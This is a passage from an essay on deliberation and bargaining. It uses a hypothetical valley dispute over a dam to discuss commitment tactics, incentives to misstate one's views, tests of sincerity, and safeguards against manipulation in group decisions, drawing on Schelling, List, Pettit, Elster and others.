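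But if both sides bind themselves, they may end up in court. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter, where each offer becomes binding when its writer signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can accept the other's terms.

Schelling also described a tactic that closely resembles specification. A bargainer who has decided to give way needs an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of his original commitment. His opponent can help by showing him that the concession is consistent with his principles. An opponent can also weaken a commitment by arguing that a word in it, such as "productivity", is ambiguous. The spokesman's question about the reservoir may have been such a move. A new wording could satisfy Richardson's definition whatever the spokesman's motive.

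### Reasons to misstate one's views

Discussion can also go wrong when people say what they don't believe. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that a group may be unable to combine its members' judgements consistently, even if each member is consistent. Dietrich and List later asked when members have reason to report their judgements honestly. In their example, a committee must decide whether a lecturer deserves tenure, which requires being good at both teaching and research.

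| Member | Good at teaching | Good at research | Deserves tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee could vote on teaching and research separately and let the results decide tenure. If everyone votes honestly, the lecturer gets it. But the third member can prevent this by voting that the research is poor, although she thinks it is good. If she cares only about the outcome, she has a reason to lie.

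Other voting rules have this problem too. Dietrich and List proved that, under some mild conditions, only a dictatorship is completely safe from such manipulation when questions are connected in this way. The rule must accept any consistent and complete set of judgements from each member, always produce a consistent and complete answer, and allow the group's answer to each open question to go either way.

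Members who care about getting the reasons right have no such motive to lie when they vote on the reasons. Defenders of deliberative democracy often expect people to care about reasons, while economists often expect them to care about outcomes. Dietrich and List say that which of these people care about is an empirical question. They also point out that believing something differs from wanting the group to believe it. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet and still want a committee to deny it, because the committee's answer will determine his taxes.

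In the valley, a farmer who cares only about the dam has a reason to say whatever makes the river group more likely to accept the dam. He may say that he would be heartbroken to lose the trout, or that he has only ever thought of the low meadows as pasture. If the group's members believe him, they may revise their end to accommodate concerns that nobody has.

List and Pettit suggested encouraging an ethos in which people approve of one another's honesty, but admitted that it was hard to see how to do this. Such an ethos would also require people to be able to recognise honesty.

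### Telling revision from pretence

The political theorist Jon Elster studied this problem in the assemblies that drafted the American constitution and the French constitution of 1791. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* quotes two signs that Elster thought could help distinguish a genuine change of mind from opportunism, though he considered neither infallible. One is that a speaker openly disowns an earlier view and tries to correct earlier decisions. The other is that a speaker accepts a moral argument that goes against their own interests.

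Suppose the farmers say they no longer need every field to stay dry, and offer to pay for a fish pass in the dam to show a mediator that they mean it. If looking open-minded gets them the dam instead of the coin toss, they gain 5, so a fish pass that costs them the equivalent of 1 would be worth offering even if they were pretending. To convince the mediator, the concession would have to cost them more than they could gain by pretending, and even then it might only show that they were desperate for a deal.

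The mediator could also check what they do when nobody from the river group is around. If they have stopped raising the banks around the low meadows, that is stronger evidence than a speech. Public speeches are particularly weak evidence. According to Damele, Elster found that an audience discourages speakers from admitting self-interest and makes it harder for them to back down. Closed meetings make it easier for people to change their minds, but they also push the discussion towards bargaining.

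Damele's example comes from a closed commission drafting the Italian constitution in 1946. The Christian Democrat Amintore Fanfani had signed a motion to keep general programmes out of the text. When leading Communists and Christian Democrats objected, he partly came round to the view that a constitution could contain a programme, and the commission passed an ambiguous version of the motion. Damele thinks Fanfani's shift would have been very difficult in a public session, and notes that a change of mind can help people agree even if it isn't genuine. It is hard to tell from the record whether Fanfani was persuaded or was trying to help the commission agree.

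The best evidence of sincerity is probably how people respond to consequences they did not foresee. If the farmers now say that security means dry houses, the mediator can ask about the hamlet downstream, where houses would flood if the farmers released water from the dam in a storm. Farmers who meant what they said should accept that this counts against the dam, while farmers who were pretending are more likely to make up a new exception.

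The test has to be unexpected. Suppose the mediator thinks a farmer is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, and that 90% of sincere farmers would accept the point about the hamlet but only 30% of pretenders would. If a farmer accepts it, the probability that he is sincere rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If pretenders have heard about the test and 80% of them now accept the point, the probability rises only to about 53%.

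However, an honest farmer could pass the same test without having revised his ends, because he might have cared about the hamlet all along. To find out whether his ends have changed, the mediator also needs to know what they were before. Some farmers may have reason to hide a real change, since a side that seems immovable can often get better terms.

Pretence can sometimes be useful to the other side. Elster wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which he meant that selfish speakers may have to argue in impartial terms. A farmer who has told a public meeting that all he wants is dry houses will find it awkward to reject a pond that keeps them dry. He may accept it without having changed his ends.

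### Three protections and their costs

The river group could refuse to revise its ends unless the farmers revise theirs at the same time. This would stop the drift towards the dam, but it fits badly with reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reasoner as someone guided by her assessment of her reasons as she tries to reach a well-supported answer. The farmers' stubbornness has no bearing on whether an undisturbed flow makes a river alive. A member who accepts the point about the weir but keeps defending the flow until the farmers revise their ends is misstating her own view.

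She can hold back her concessions, though. The group can accept the point about the weir at once, because it concerns only the members' own past, but wait for some sign of regard from the farmers before letting regard for them decide anything. Each side may then wait for the other to begin. The group also can't observe the farmers' ends directly, so the farmers could answer a real revision with a pretended one.

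Another protection is to write down the old end, with the reasons for it, and agree to reopen the question in a few years. This works well for a pond, because the farmers can switch off the pump. It does much less for a dam, which may have destroyed the spawning grounds before the review. The members who conduct the review will also have the new values, so they may approve of what they did. They could ask the member who voted against removing the weir to argue for the old end. But reopening the question gives the farmers another chance to press for more, and favours whichever side is slower to tire. The farmers may also be reluctant to pay for a pump they might have to switch off.

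The group could instead use the talks only to establish facts and find new options, and bargain over the rest. With the values from March, this leads to the coin toss, worth 5 to each side, if both can be trusted to honour it. The deep compromise was worth 8 to each side by their new values, but it was never available if the farmers would not revise their ends, so the group loses the chance of it only if it has misjudged them.

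Spang (2021) argues in *Why a Fair Compromise Requires Deliberation* that bargaining also encourages people to try to win, by deception if necessary, and gives them no deep understanding of each other's reasons. Voting on outcomes alone has a similar drawback in Dietrich and List's account. It removes the motive to lie about the reasons but leaves the group without agreed ones. If the two sides settle on a pond by bargaining, they will have no shared purpose to guide them in a dry January.

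Discussing facts is also less safe than it sounds. Meirowitz (2005) analysed institutions that combine people's information with their preferences, and found that those who expect to be in the minority have an incentive to misrepresent what they know. If fewer than three participants have a relevant piece of information, and people's political leanings are not closely correlated, no institution can fully combine people's information and preferences without payments between participants. So the valley should have several people from different camps count the salmon, rather than rely on one member of the river group.

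*Strategic Uses of Argument* (Elster 1995) describes how negotiators can also present threats as facts. "We will take you to court" is a threat, while "disputes like this usually end in court" sounds like a neutral forecast and may have the same effect. Schelling proposed a narrow agenda as a remedy for some threats. Negotiators authorized to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, for example, are harder to threaten with a tariff on something else.

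Sometimes the group shouldn't negotiate at all. Schelling noted that a party that prefers the status quo may keep it by making itself unavailable for talks. The river group is in that position if deadlock leaves the river untouched and does no other harm. The members may still want to hear why their neighbours need water, but they can do that without negotiating over the river.

### Learning from a critic who never learns

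People can usefully think about their ends with someone who will not reconsider his own. Mill learned something about happiness from Wordsworth's poems, though Wordsworth did not have to learn anything from Mill. A farmer who will always want the dam might remind the river group about the weir. Even if he does so only to embarrass them, their old wording still conflicts with their pride in removing the weir. He may even be more useful than a friendlier critic, who might drop the subject to keep the peace.

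The group can gain from such a lesson. Suppose the point about the weir raises the pond's value to 8 for the members, while the dam stays at 0 and no works at 10. The farmers still value the pond at 4. Nash's solution is now a lottery with a five-in-six chance of the pond and a one-in-six chance of the dam. It is worth 5 to the farmers, the same as the coin toss, and about 6.7 to the river group, up from 5. By the group's March values the lottery is worth only about 3.3, but the members can still defend the change by citing their pride in removing the weir.

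However, a critic with a fixed aim will choose arguments that suit it. The farmer will mention the weir, which helps the case for disturbing the river, and leave out the year when low water killed the trout. Everything he says may be true and still give a badly wrong impression. The members can correct for this by looking for what he left out and by asking someone with a different aim, such as the miller downstream.
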